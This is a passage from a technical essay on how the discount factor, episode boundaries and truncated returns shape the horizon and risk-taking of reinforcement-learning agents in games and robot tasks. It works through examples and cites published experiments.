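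$$\frac{\gamma^{\,n-t}\,b}{\gamma^{\,m-t}\,a} = \gamma^{\,n-m}\,\frac{b}{a}$$

and *t* has dropped out. If the agent ranks *b* above *a* now, it will do so at every moment until *a* arrives.

Among rules in which a reward's weight depends only on its delay, only exponential discounting keeps preferences consistent over time. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) attributes this result to Robert Strotz (1955). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states that preferences stay consistent if and only if the weights are proportional to γ^t, for some γ between 0 and 1.

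A hard cutoff, for example, would make an agent actually change its mind. Suppose an agent counts the next 100 steps in full and ignores everything after them. Offered either 1 point in 90 steps or 3 points in 110 steps, it plans to take the 1 point. Ten steps later, both rewards are inside its window and it switches to the 3 points. An agent with γ = 0.99 prefers the 3 points throughout, because after discounting for the extra 20 steps they are still worth 3 × 0.99²⁰ = 2.45 points, compared with 1. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) makes the general point that a sliding window of fixed size is inconsistent over time, while a fixed lifetime, whose end gets closer with each step, is consistent.

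Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, show the difference in a simulation. Their agent knows its environment completely and can take 4 points at any step, or earn 1,000 points by choosing the other action six times in a row. They counted no inconsistent actions under exponential discounting at any γ they tried. They also tested hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward *k* steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κ*k*). At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 points now and start on the 1,000 at the next step, so it never started. The researchers counted 200 inconsistent actions in that run.

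What changes for an exponentially discounting agent is the distance to the loss. Suppose each attack in a match earns 0.01 points for damage straight away but lowers the chance of winning by five percentage points. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, those five points cost 0.1 at the end of the match. If the end is *k* steps away, the agent attacks when

$$0.01 > 0.1\,\gamma^k$$

At γ = 0.99, the gain from an attack outweighs the discounted later loss until 229 steps, or 15.3 seconds, before the end. The agent attacks until then and holds back afterwards. It values damage and victory the same throughout, but the damage from an attack is always immediate, while the later loss is discounted less with every step.

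In this example, the agent chooses each time between an attack now and an outcome that is nearer than it was at the previous attack. The ranking of two fixed future events never reverses. The agent can become cautious without detecting danger in a new way or registering that it is losing.

### Published examples of the switch

Researchers have built several tiny environments in which the best policy changes with γ. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, use one with a single decision, where going left brings 1 point at once and going right brings 2 points after five steps. The agent goes left when γ is small and right when it is large. They add that above some critical γ, the best policy under discounting is also the best in the long run, but that critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which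 a designer usually doesn't know beforehand.

In Lamont and colleagues' environment with rewards of 4 and 1,000 points, the agent collected 792 points over 200 steps at every tested γ up to 0.4 and 33,000 at every tested γ from 0.6 upwards. At 0.5 it wavered between the two policies. An exact calculation from the rewards puts the switch earlier, at a γ of about 0.36. The agent estimated the value of its options by sampling possible futures, and at 0.4 it evidently missed the better plan. So even a planner with a perfect model of its environment can act more short-sightedly than its discount factor requires.

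Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe a fork that comes closest to reckless play. The left branch pays 10 points immediately. The right branch pays nothing on the first step, 50 points on the second and −50 on the third, for a total of zero. The discounted value of going right is

$$50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$$

which is more than 10 when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. With a lower γ the agent takes the 10 points because it gives too little weight to the 50. With a higher γ it takes them because it gives enough weight to the loss. In between it goes for the 50 and discounts the damage that follows.

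Lengthening a very short horizon can thus make play worse before making it better, because the agent starts to take the reward into account before the later loss. In the lives model, by contrast, the score never falls as γ rises, because the extra points and the risk both start on the same step.

A second fork in the same work, which lacks this complication, offers 10 points now or a jackpot of 200 four steps later. The jackpot becomes the better choice once γ rises above about 0.47.

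Samiei and colleagues also trained simple learners, which store a separate value for each state and action, on larger grids. In one task, the agent had up to 5,000 steps to collect 40 items. The researchers tested ten discount factors, including 1 (no discounting). The best was 0.938, a mean horizon of 16 steps, when the items lay in tight clusters, and 0.969, or 32 steps, when they were more scattered. In another task, with a valuable prize that disappeared after 2,116 steps and smaller rewards in each of four rooms, the best mean horizon was 128 steps.

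These scores come from trained agents, so they mix the effect of γ on the best policy with its effect on learning. They do suggest that the length of an episode is a poor guide to the horizon an agent needs. If the next item is always close and picking it up doesn't reduce later rewards, a horizon of a second or two may be enough for a game that lasts several minutes. Lives and ammunition are different because using them now leaves fewer for later.

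### When burning lives is the right play

Early risk-taking does not prove that an agent has a short horizon. If the lives model is changed so that safe play carries no risk and the game stops after 9,000 steps, one life is enough to reach the end. An agent that always plays safely scores 9,000 points and finishes with two unused lives, which are worth nothing once the game is over. If it instead plays riskily until it has one life left, it earns an extra point on each of about 100 steps and scores roughly 9,100.

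Spending the spare lives is therefore the best policy at every stage of the game, even without discounting. The agent would spend two lives in the first seven seconds and guard the last one for nearly ten minutes, as a viewer would expect from an agent with a steep discount. The result is the same when safe play carries a small risk, provided the clock is so short that the spare lives would probably go unused.

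The two agents do differ at the end. The undiscounted agent, if it can see the clock, starts taking risks with its last life about 35 steps before the finish, because it has almost no future reward left to lose. The discounted agent in the original lives model doesn't make this late switch, because its planning horizon stays the same length throughout.

Military operations research has studied the same question for ammunition since Klinger and Brown posed it in 1968. In *The Fighter Problem*, Bartroff and Samuel-Cahn (2011) consider an aircraft trying to shoot down as many enemies as possible in a limited time. Enemies arrive at random, and each extra missile fired at one of them raises the chance of a kill by less than the missile before. They prove for two cases, an aircraft that cannot be shot down and one that is shot down whenever it fails to kill an enemy, that the best number of missiles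 to fire at an enemy never falls as the remaining time gets shorter. So when the time limit is real, it is better to save missiles early and use them more freely near the end.

Discounting distorts when an agent uses its spare resources. In one example, an invulnerable aircraft has two missiles, each with a 0.5 probability of hitting, and enemies arrive every ten seconds on average. Firing both missiles at the present enemy yields 0.75 expected kills. Firing one yields 0.5 expected kills now and another 0.5 if a second enemy arrives before the game ends. Without discounting, the aircraft should fire both at once only if the chance of a second enemy is below one half, which is true in the last 6.9 seconds.

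Without the clock, an agent with a mean horizon of 6.7 seconds has a 6.7/(6.7 + 10), or 0.4, chance of meeting a second enemy before the horizon ends. It therefore fires both missiles at the first enemy, however early in the game, although this suits only the last few seconds.

But saving missiles is not always best. Bartroff and Samuel-Cahn show that an aircraft with two missiles should fire both at the first enemy, however much time remains, if every failure to kill is fatal and each missile hits with a probability below one half. Under these conditions, the second missile is more useful for surviving the first encounter than for winning the next. With a hit probability of 0.4, firing both yields 0.64 expected kills, while firing one at a time yields at most 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.56.

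An aircraft that only wants to survive faces a similar choice. Bartroff, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn (2010), in *The Spend-It-All Region and Small Time Results for the Continuous Bomber Problem*, treat ammunition as a quantity that can be divided at will. When any surviving enemy is certain to destroy the aircraft, and *t* more enemies are expected, their formula means that it should fire its whole stock at the present enemy if doing so kills with a probability of at most

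$$\frac{1}{1+t}$$

That probability is 50% when one more enemy is expected and 9% when ten more are. A nearly empty magazine is therefore a good reason to fire everything, and an observer who sees only the firing can't tell whether the agent fires for this reason or because it has a short horizon.

Impatience can also come from learning. In *“Superstition” in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a game in which the player hands points to one of three bankers and gets more back later. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 steps, the red one 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue one 5 into 10 after 90. All five trained agents ended up using only the green banker, which pays back soonest.

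Discounting at a γ of 0.99 would not explain that behavior, though it looks like the result of steep discounting. The red banker's 15 points would be worth 8.2 at the moment of investing, a gain of 1.2 over the 7 points paid in, while the green banker's gain would be only 0.7. Only the blue banker would be a losing investment. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the agents either failed to notice the red banker's better return or failed to connect the late reward with the investment. They did not vary γ, so their experiment cannot show whether the cause was a short horizon or a failure to learn about delayed rewards.

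## How episode boundaries and truncated returns change what the agent foresees

Two agents with the same γ can plan over very different stretches of a game. The episode boundaries and the number of observed rewards used in each update also affect how much of the future the agents' value estimates reflect.

### Time limits

Training programs often stop play after a fixed number of steps and start a new episode so that the agent meets more varied situations. This is a truncation if the game could have continued, while a termination is a real end of the game. A one-step update normally moves the value function towards *r* + γ$\hat v$(*s′*), where *r* is the reward and $\hat v$(*s′*) is the current estimate for the next state. At a termination, the update uses *r* alone. If a program treats a truncation as a termination, it uses *r* alone there too. The value function is then trained as if no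 reward could follow, even if the agent still had three lives and nine minutes of play.

If the agent can't see the cut coming, the same state sometimes gets a target that includes the future and sometimes one that doesn't, and the estimate settles in between. Suppose one step in *N* runs into a cut, whatever the state. The average target is then

$$r + \gamma\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)\hat v(s')$$

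which is the target of an agent with the lower discount factor γ(1 − 1/*N*). With γ = 0.999 and *N* = 1,000, the product is 0.998, and the mean horizon falls by half, from 1,000 steps to 500. At Atari's 15 steps a second, that is a drop from 67 seconds to 33. In the lives model, an agent with γ = 0.999 plays safely with up to five lives, but at 0.998 it does so only with three or fewer. The loss is smaller when γ is already low: at γ = 0.99, the same cuts shorten the mean horizon from 100 steps to 91.

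This is only an approximation, because episodes are not cut off equally often in every state. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the risk of being cut off in a given state depends on what the agent does. If it stays in its starting state for a whole episode of *T* steps, it is cut off there once in *T* steps, but if it always leaves immediately, it is never cut off there.

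*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* examines two ways to handle episodes cut off by a time limit. Partial-episode bootstrapping keeps the term $\gamma \hat v(s')$ at the cutoff as an estimate of the rewards the agent would have gone on to collect. The other method treats the cutoff as a real end and adds the remaining time to the agent's input.

Pardo and colleagues compared the resulting agents on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, standing still is free, and the episode is cut off after three steps. They trained the agents by Q-learning with γ = 0.99. The standard agent, with neither repair, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. In cells that did not adjoin a goal, one update in three fell at the cut, so the effective discount factor was 0.99 × 2/3 = 0.66. By the researchers'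 formula, a cell two moves from the larger goal had a value of 31.3, compared with 47.5 without the cuts. The agent that bootstrapped at the cut learned to go for the goal worth 50. The agent that could see the time remaining went for the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stood still.

The right repair depends on whether the time limit is part of the game. If it is, good play changes as time runs out, and an agent that isn't given the remaining time can't adapt. In one of the study's examples, the agent can jump for 1 point but then loses a point on every later step, so it should jump on the last step. In another, a car sits in a queue nine places from an exit, which carries the only reward. Staying in line has a 50% chance of moving the car up, while overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it up and a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. An agent given the remaining time learned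 to adjust its choice to both the time and the distance left. Agents without that information could only learn a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position.

If the time limit exists only in training, an agent that can see the clock learns to act as if nothing after the limit matters. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward in episodes of 300 steps. When it could see the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which gained distance but would have led to a fall had the simulation continued. A game-playing agent could learn the same habit if its training episodes covered only the first minute of a ten-minute match and treated the cutoff as the end of the game. It would have no reason to save lives or ammunition for the other nine minutes.

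Bootstrapping at the cut let the robot learn to keep going. After training on episodes of 200 steps, it could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard one. An agent trained on short episodes therefore need not have a short horizon, provided the value estimates at the cut are reliable.

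Pardo and colleagues also compared agents with and without a clock on 19 standard control tasks, nearly all with a limit of 1,000 steps. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. At γ = 0.99, the agents without a clock often matched the others at first but then stopped improving, because better play made them reach the limit more often. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested bootstrapping at the time limit with a different algorithm, averaging ten runs per task. It helped most with two simulated robots that reached the limit more readily than the others.

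These gains probably don't come mainly from the longer horizon, which is 100 steps instead of 91 by the approximation. Removing the contradictory targets also makes learning steadier. The horizon effect is even smaller in Atari games. Pardo and colleagues note that agents hardly ever reach the usual five-minute limit, and even if they always did, the mean horizon at γ = 0.99 would fall only from 100 steps to 98.

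### Lost lives

The practice of ending an Atari training episode at each lost life goes back to Mnih and colleagues (2015), though their test games still ran to the end. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) lists three later agents that did the same. Some programs restart the game when a life is lost. Others, as *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) explains, let play continue and only mark the lost life as a termination in the stored experience, so the agent still sees the later parts of the game.

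Either way, the value function learns that no reward follows a lost life. Almost all Atari games give only positive rewards, so in these games a future return of zero is the worst possible. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) concludes that this in effect trains the agent to avoid losing a life at all costs, and *Observe and Look Further* describes the resulting agent as risk averse.

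In the lives model, the recklessness with spare lives disappears. At γ = 0.99, safe play is now worth 83.5 and risky play 67.1 on every life, values that previously applied only to the last life, so the agent plays all three lives safely. Its expected score rises from 700 to the full 1,500 with the same discount factor. It acts as if losing a life meant losing 83.5 points. That is more than the discounted value of a spare life, which was 39.1 with two lives left, but far less than the 500 points that a safely played life earns. At γ = 0.95 the practice changes nothing, because the agent takes risks even with its last life.

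The effect on scores varies by game. Roderick and colleagues trained deep Q-networks with and without ending episodes at lost lives on Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball to destroy bricks, and Seaquest, a more complex submarine game. In Breakout, ending episodes at lost lives made scores rise much faster early on, but the other agent reached similar scores about halfway through training, with more variation. In Seaquest, ending episodes at lost lives gave clearly better scores throughout. Castro and colleagues, averaging five runs, found that the choice could make a dramatic difference, though less so for the deep Q-network than for newer agents. These comparisons measure scores, not how much risk the agents took with each life, so they are consistent with the lives model's prediction but don't test it directly.

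Losing a life can be the best move, although Roderick and colleagues find such a situation hard to imagine. Suppose the agent is trapped in a corner where it can score no more points, and losing a life would return it to the start with two lives left. Under safe play, those two lives would bring in 1,000 points in the lives model. But if the program marks the lost life as the end of the episode, dying and staying are both worth zero, so the agent has no reason to leave. Using up spare lives was also the best choice in the earlier ten-minute example, where safe play carried no risk, but an agent trained to treat a lost life as the end would lose only about 100 of 9,100 points there.

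Treating a lost life as termination hurt scores in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of linked rooms with keys, doors and traps. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent given a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations averaged 1,127 points after 200 million frames when only the end of the game counted as termination, and 143 when lost lives did too. The paper calls this evidence anecdotal and attributes the gap to the difference between losing a life and starting a new episode.

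The practice can even make death attractive. If a game gives mostly negative rewards, a future worth zero is better than playing on, and *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes that the agent will then try to end the episode as quickly as possible. The study removes the end-of-episode signal by bootstrapping through death, even at the end of the game. Its agents are rewarded only for encountering the unexpected, so they have a reason to avoid dying only if what follows is boring.

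Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. They acknowledge that this often makes it hard for agents to learn what a lost life means, but they doubt that the life-loss signal helps overall, and they want agents to rely on as little game-specific information as possible. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) repeats the recommendation, and *Beyond The Rainbow* concludes from a comparison on three games that results with and without the signal are not comparable.

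The episode boundary used in testing also affects scores. *AtariBench* (2026) tests general vision-language models on Atari games. When games ran until the player had lost every life, a prompt that made avoiding hits the top priority raised the average reward of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 177.9 to 195.4. The benchmark therefore scores a fixed 30 seconds of play and restarts the game immediately if it ends early. This makes the scores depend less on how much risk a model takes, but it also means that dying lowers the score less than it would in the original games.

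### Truncated returns

Even if every boundary is in the right place, an update may use only some of the rewards that followed an action. An *n*-step return adds up the first *n* observed rewards and uses the value function for the rest:

$$G_t^{(n)} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}R_{t+n} + \gamma^n\,\hat v(S_{t+n})$$

As with one-step bootstrapping, a small *n* does not shorten the horizon if the value function is accurate. If its estimates are all zero, as they may be at the start of training, the agent learns only from the next *n* rewards.

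Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analyse in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, blends the returns for all values of *n*. An action's advantage is the amount by which its expected return exceeds that of the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. The estimate is

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\,\hat v(S_{t+1}) - \hat v(S_t)$$

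where $\delta_t$ is the error in the value function's prediction at step *t*, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the blend. With λ = 0, the estimate uses one observed reward and bootstraps the rest. With λ = 1, it uses every observed reward to the end of the episode.

A reward that arrives *l* steps later enters the estimate directly with weight (γλ)$^l$. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, γλ is 0.9405, so this weight halves every 11.3 steps, or 0.75 seconds in Atari. The discount alone halves every 69 steps. For a reward 100 steps away, the direct weight is only 0.6% of its weight in the objective (0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.006). The rest has to come through the value estimates of the states in between.

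An inaccurate value function can therefore make an agent look more impatient than its γ implies. At γ = 0.99, the agent with a bomb that would be worth three times as much on a later convoy should wait up to 7.3 seconds. Suppose its value function gives the same estimate whether or not it still holds the bomb. Updates with λ = 0.95 then favour waiting only if 3 × 0.9405$^k$ is more than 1, where *k* is the number of steps until the convoy arrives. This lowers the limit to 1.2 seconds. The limit returns to 7.3 seconds once the value function correctly estimates what the bomb is worth.

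Schulman and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. A γ below 1 biases the agent away from the undiscounted goal however accurate the value function is, while a λ below 1 adds bias only if the value function is inaccurate. They found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ, probably for this reason. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) reports that a lower λ sped up early progress, because the estimates varied less between episodes, but values closer to 1 gave better final performance.

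Raising γ alone changes the direct weights only slightly. *First return, then explore* (2020) trains some of its Atari agents with γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95. The mean horizon is ten times as long as with γ = 0.99, but the half-life of the direct weights rises only from 11.3 steps to 13.3. The program also collects experience in batches of 128 steps, or 8.5 seconds, so anything an action causes after its batch ends can affect the update only through the value function.

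### Finite games without discounting

If the designer sets γ = 1 for a game that always ends, the agent's horizon is the time left in the game. In a ten-minute match, the horizon starts at ten minutes and shrinks to zero by the end.

However, the agent needs to know how much time is left. If episodes end on average once every *N* steps and the agent can't see the end coming, the effective discount factor at γ = 1 is 1 − 1/*N*. Its mean horizon then stays at *N* steps even as the end approaches. Learning also becomes harder, since the same state may precede a thousand more rewards or none. In Pardo and colleagues' control tasks, agents at γ = 1 often failed badly without a clock and did much better with one. Removing the discount made the hopping robot without a clock too cautious, and it learned to stay where it was and collect a small reward for not falling.

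Giving the agent the remaining time does not remove every difficulty. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, trained simulated robots on tasks of up to 2,000 steps and included the remaining time in the input. In the hardest test of foresight, a robot had to visit 15 zones, each with its own deadline, and the episode ended if it missed one. Each new zone earned a point, so rushing to the nearest zone earned a point sooner but could make the robot miss a deadline elsewhere. Although the goal was undiscounted, ordinary PPO did worse at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.99 on all three tasks they tried.

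The researchers attribute this to the variance of the returns. When they ran the same policy 20 times from the same starting state, the variance of the undiscounted return grew steeply with episode length, while at γ = 0.99 it stayed fairly low. They then changed PPO so that its value function predicted both the mean and the variance of the return, which made updates more cautious in states with very uncertain returns. With this change, undiscounted training matched or beat ordinary discounted PPO on all three tasks and was clearly better on the task with deadlines, though it generally needed more experience.

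The researchers also checked whether the discounted agent was failing at its own objective or succeeding at the wrong one. They compared it with another agent, trained at γ = 1 with a hand-designed division of the task into zones. On the task with deadlines, this agent beat the discounted PPO agent when all rewards counted in full but lost to it when the researchers scored both at γ = 0.99, which suggests that the discounted agent was succeeding at the wrong objective.

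## Why designers accept short horizons

When a short horizon makes an agent waste lives, raising γ to fix this often lowers the agent's score, even the undiscounted score that the designer cares about. A low γ biases the objective, but it also makes returns less noisy and limits how far errors in the value function can build up.

### Noise and errors over a long horizon

Suppose the agent in the shooting game hits a one-point ship on 10% of its steps, independently of everything else. The reward on a single step then has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of σ² = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The variances of independent rewards add up, and weighting a reward by $\gamma^k$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^{2k}$. The return over *H* steps therefore has variance

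$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \sigma^2\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{2k} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\gamma^{2H}}{1-\gamma^2}$$

With γ = 1 the sum is *H*σ², so the variance grows in proportion to the game's length. With a lower γ the variance levels off at σ²/(1 − γ²), which is roughly σ² times half the mean horizon. The table gives the results for a ten-minute game of 9,000 steps. Its last column is the number of games needed to estimate the average return with a standard error of a quarter of a point.

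| γ | Average return | Standard deviation | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 2.1 | 72 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 6.7 | 720 |
| 1 | 900 | 28.5 | 12,960 |

An agent learns by comparing actions, and a short horizon can make small differences between them easier to detect. Suppose that dodging left earns half a point more than dodging right, within a second. Detecting the difference takes a few hundred games at γ = 0.99 but tens of thousands at γ = 1, because luck over the next ten minutes obscures it. If the half point comes five minutes later, however, a γ of 0.99 removes it almost entirely from the return, and collecting more data does not restore it.

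Rewards in real games are rarely independent. One early mistake can deprive the agent of every later reward, and in the worst case the variance of the total reward grows with the square of the game's length.

Bootstrapping reduces this noise by replacing most of the observed rewards with an estimate, but it passes on the estimate's errors. Suppose each update adds an error of at most ε and carries over γ times the error in the next state's value. The total error *e* then satisfies *e* ≤ ε + γ*e*, so it can reach ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99 and 1,000ε at γ = 0.999. The usual error is smaller because errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

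### Better Tetris with a lower discount factor

One example comes from Tetris, where a cleared line counts the same whenever it comes, so the natural discount factor is 1. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (2008), Petrik and Scherrer used approximate value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation and fits the resulting values to a formula based on standard board features. They tried discount factors from 0.8 to 1, with ten learning runs for each, and scored the policies by the undiscounted number of lines cleared, averaged over 100 games.

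The Tetris program did best at a γ of about 0.84 to 0.88, clearing slightly more than 20,000 lines per game. At γ = 1 it cleared about 4,000. The best earlier results with methods of this kind were around 6,000. Each step is one piece, so the best agents had a mean horizon of six to eight pieces in games that lasted about 50,000 pieces. A perfect calculation at γ = 1 would by definition produce a policy that clears at least as many lines as any other, so the fivefold advantage must come from errors in the calculation.

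Petrik and Scherrer offer two explanations. One uses standard worst-case bounds on the loss from planning with a discount factor β below the true γ:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma-\beta}{(1-\beta)(1-\gamma)}\,r_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2\beta}{(1-\beta)^3}\,\varepsilon\, r_{\max}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and ε is the error from one round of fitting, as a share of the largest possible return. The first term is the loss from using the wrong objective, and it disappears at β = γ. The second is the loss from fitting errors, and it rises steeply with β. In their example, γ is 0.9, the largest reward is 10 and ε is 1%. The bound is 180 at β = 0.9 but about 69 at its minimum, near β = 0.77.

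They do not think this fully explains the result, because the bounds are loose. In the example, the largest possible return is 100, so a loss of 180 is impossible. They calculate that at γ = 0.999 the standard bound can overstate the true error by a factor of up to 1,000.

Petrik and Scherrer's other explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sparse. The board is ten squares wide and a piece covers four, so completing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, but fitting errors can enter at every step. Lowering the discount factor therefore removes more error than reward. This is plausible, but the proof covers only very poor value functions. With a true γ of 0.99, it predicts a gain from lowering the discount factor to a β of 0.89 or less only when the approximation error ε is at least 0.4, and giving every state the same value already achieves an error of 0.5. Petrik and Scherrer recommend finding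 the best γ by trial.

### Short horizons when data are scarce

A short horizon can help even when the agent calculates its policy exactly. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that estimate the rules of a small environment from sample play and then calculate the best policy for those rules. Such a policy can overfit, meaning that it suits accidents of the sample and does badly in the real environment.

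The discount factor γ controls how many policies the agent is choosing between. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in each state can be best, assuming there are no ties. As γ rises, more policies become candidates and none drops out. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies are candidates once γ is high enough. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the number of candidates appears to grow gradually, so γ can be tuned to limit overfitting.

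Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments of that size. For each one, they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs of random play, and planned with eleven values of γ. They then judged every policy in the true environment at γ = 0.99. Loss was typically lowest at an intermediate γ and rose on either side. The best γ increased with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 runs. Planning with γ = 0.99 therefore gave worse results than planning with a lower γ, even though the policies were judged at 0.99.

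The same pattern appeared in a search program that had the correct rules but could simulate only a limited number of possible futures. Looking an intermediate number of steps ahead worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. *HaM-World* (2026) reports something similar for an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks tested. At 20 steps, returns on three of them were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the agent's normal depth of six, because prediction errors accumulated. (A planning depth is a hard cutoff, so these results support the argument about γ only by analogy.)

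If better estimates justify a longer horizon, it makes sense to start with a low γ and raise it as the agent learns, as OpenAI did in Dota 2. *POMRL* (2022) finds that the best horizon lengthens as an agent's model improves.

### Discounting as regularisation

Regularisation is any device that stops a learner from fitting its data too closely. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, prove that a lower γ is equivalent to a particular change in the estimated rules. Suppose that with probability ε the next state comes from a fixed distribution *u*, whatever the agent did, and otherwise follows the estimated probabilities *T*. The best action values then satisfy

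$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}q(s',a') + c$$

$$c = \gamma\,\varepsilon\sum_{s'}u(s')\max_{a'}q(s',a')$$

The term *c* is the same for every state and action, so adding it to every reward does not change which policy is best. Dropping it leaves the original problem with the discount factor γ(1 − ε).

Lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.99 corresponds to an ε of 0.9%, the chance at each step that play jumps to an unrelated situation. At 15 steps a second, the agent plans as if this happened about every seven seconds on average. The number of lives after a jump doesn't depend on how many the agent has saved, so saving them is worth less. In this reading, the agent uses spare lives carelessly because it assumes its actions have less lasting influence than the data suggest.

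That assumption can protect an agent with little data, but discounting applies it badly. Rathnam and colleagues show that discounting amounts to adding imaginary observations in proportion to the real ones. With ε = 0.1, an action that the agent has tried 10 times in some state gets about one imaginary observation, and one it has tried 1,000 times gets 111. The correction should fade as evidence accumulates, but its relative weight stays the same. A short horizon can still reduce overfitting, but in their experiments, adding the same number of imaginary observations everywhere worked better than lowering γ.

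Missing information can also favour a short horizon. If an agent has no count of its shells, looking further ahead may add noise without helping it to ration them. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) generated 10,000 random environments with ten states each and merged the states into fewer and fewer distinguishable observations. The Blackwell discount factor, above which the best policy stops changing, tended to fall as the number of observations fell, and γ = 0 was enough when only one observation was left.

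They also trained PPO agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with ten agents for each combination of five γ values from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. The highest γ worked best with perfect sensors, but some shorter horizons did better than the longest under mild noise. No agent learned the task under heavy noise. One simple balancing task is weak evidence about games, but most Atari agents also act on incomplete information.

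### When the right discount factor trains a worse agent

The robot tasks of Li and colleagues show both sides of the trade-off in trained neural networks. Ordinary PPO did worse on these tasks without discounting. The researchers also tried γ = 0.9975, and they judged every agent by its undiscounted return over 500 episodes. Lower discount factors helped most on the task where each zone had a deadline.

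Yet the winning agents played short-sightedly. In one difficult layout with two zones about to expire, agents trained with γ = 0.99 always went to the nearest zone first, and most of their runs soon ended because they had ignored the expiring zones. Agents trained at γ = 1 with the variance-aware version of PPO went straight to those two zones. On the task without deadlines, Li and colleagues found that the discounted agent reached its first few zones quickly but often left outlying ones until last, so it took longer overall than an agent trained to choose zones as goals.

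On the deadline task, ordinary PPO trained at γ = 0.99 averaged 14.15 points, while two agents trained at γ = 1 did better: the variance-aware version of PPO averaged 16.19 and the agent with zones as goals averaged 21.95. With rewards discounted at γ = 0.99, the averages were 1.12, 0.67 and 0.91 respectively, so ordinary PPO had the highest. On the third task, colour matching, the agent with zones as goals scored highest on both measures, so discounting cannot explain all of ordinary PPO's weakness.

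A larger and newer test found that even a moderate increase in γ can hurt performance. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained four standard algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks with no time limit. They ran each combination of algorithm and task ten times for three million steps. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the final reward rate in 53 of the 60 combinations. Some of the losses were tiny, but on one version of a humanoid robot task they ranged from 42% to 75%. The main exception was a swimming robot task, where three of the four algorithms did better with the longer horizon, two of them by a factor of about eight.

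Part of the cause is the size of the values. If an agent earns 0.1 points per step on average, every state's value includes a common amount of 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.999. This amount doesn't help the agent choose an action, but the network has to learn it along with the much smaller differences that do. Wan and colleagues checked this by adding 100 to every reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends. Performance collapsed in almost every combination they tested. Subtracting an estimate of the average reward helped, but a high γ still did some harm.

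Outside games and robotics, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) also found that larger discount factors helped with long-range planning but made learning less stable. The agent in that study adjusts another algorithm's settings while that algorithm runs.

A designer who chooses γ by the final score may therefore end up with a reckless agent. In the lives model, the best policy at γ = 0.99 wastes two lives and scores 700 points, while the best policy at γ = 0.999 scores 1,500. But if training at 0.999 fails and produces an agent that takes risks on every life, that agent scores only 300, and the designer would sensibly keep the one that scores 700. With that algorithm and amount of training, the designer has to accept early recklessness to get an agent that learns at all.

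### The dispute over discounting as an objective

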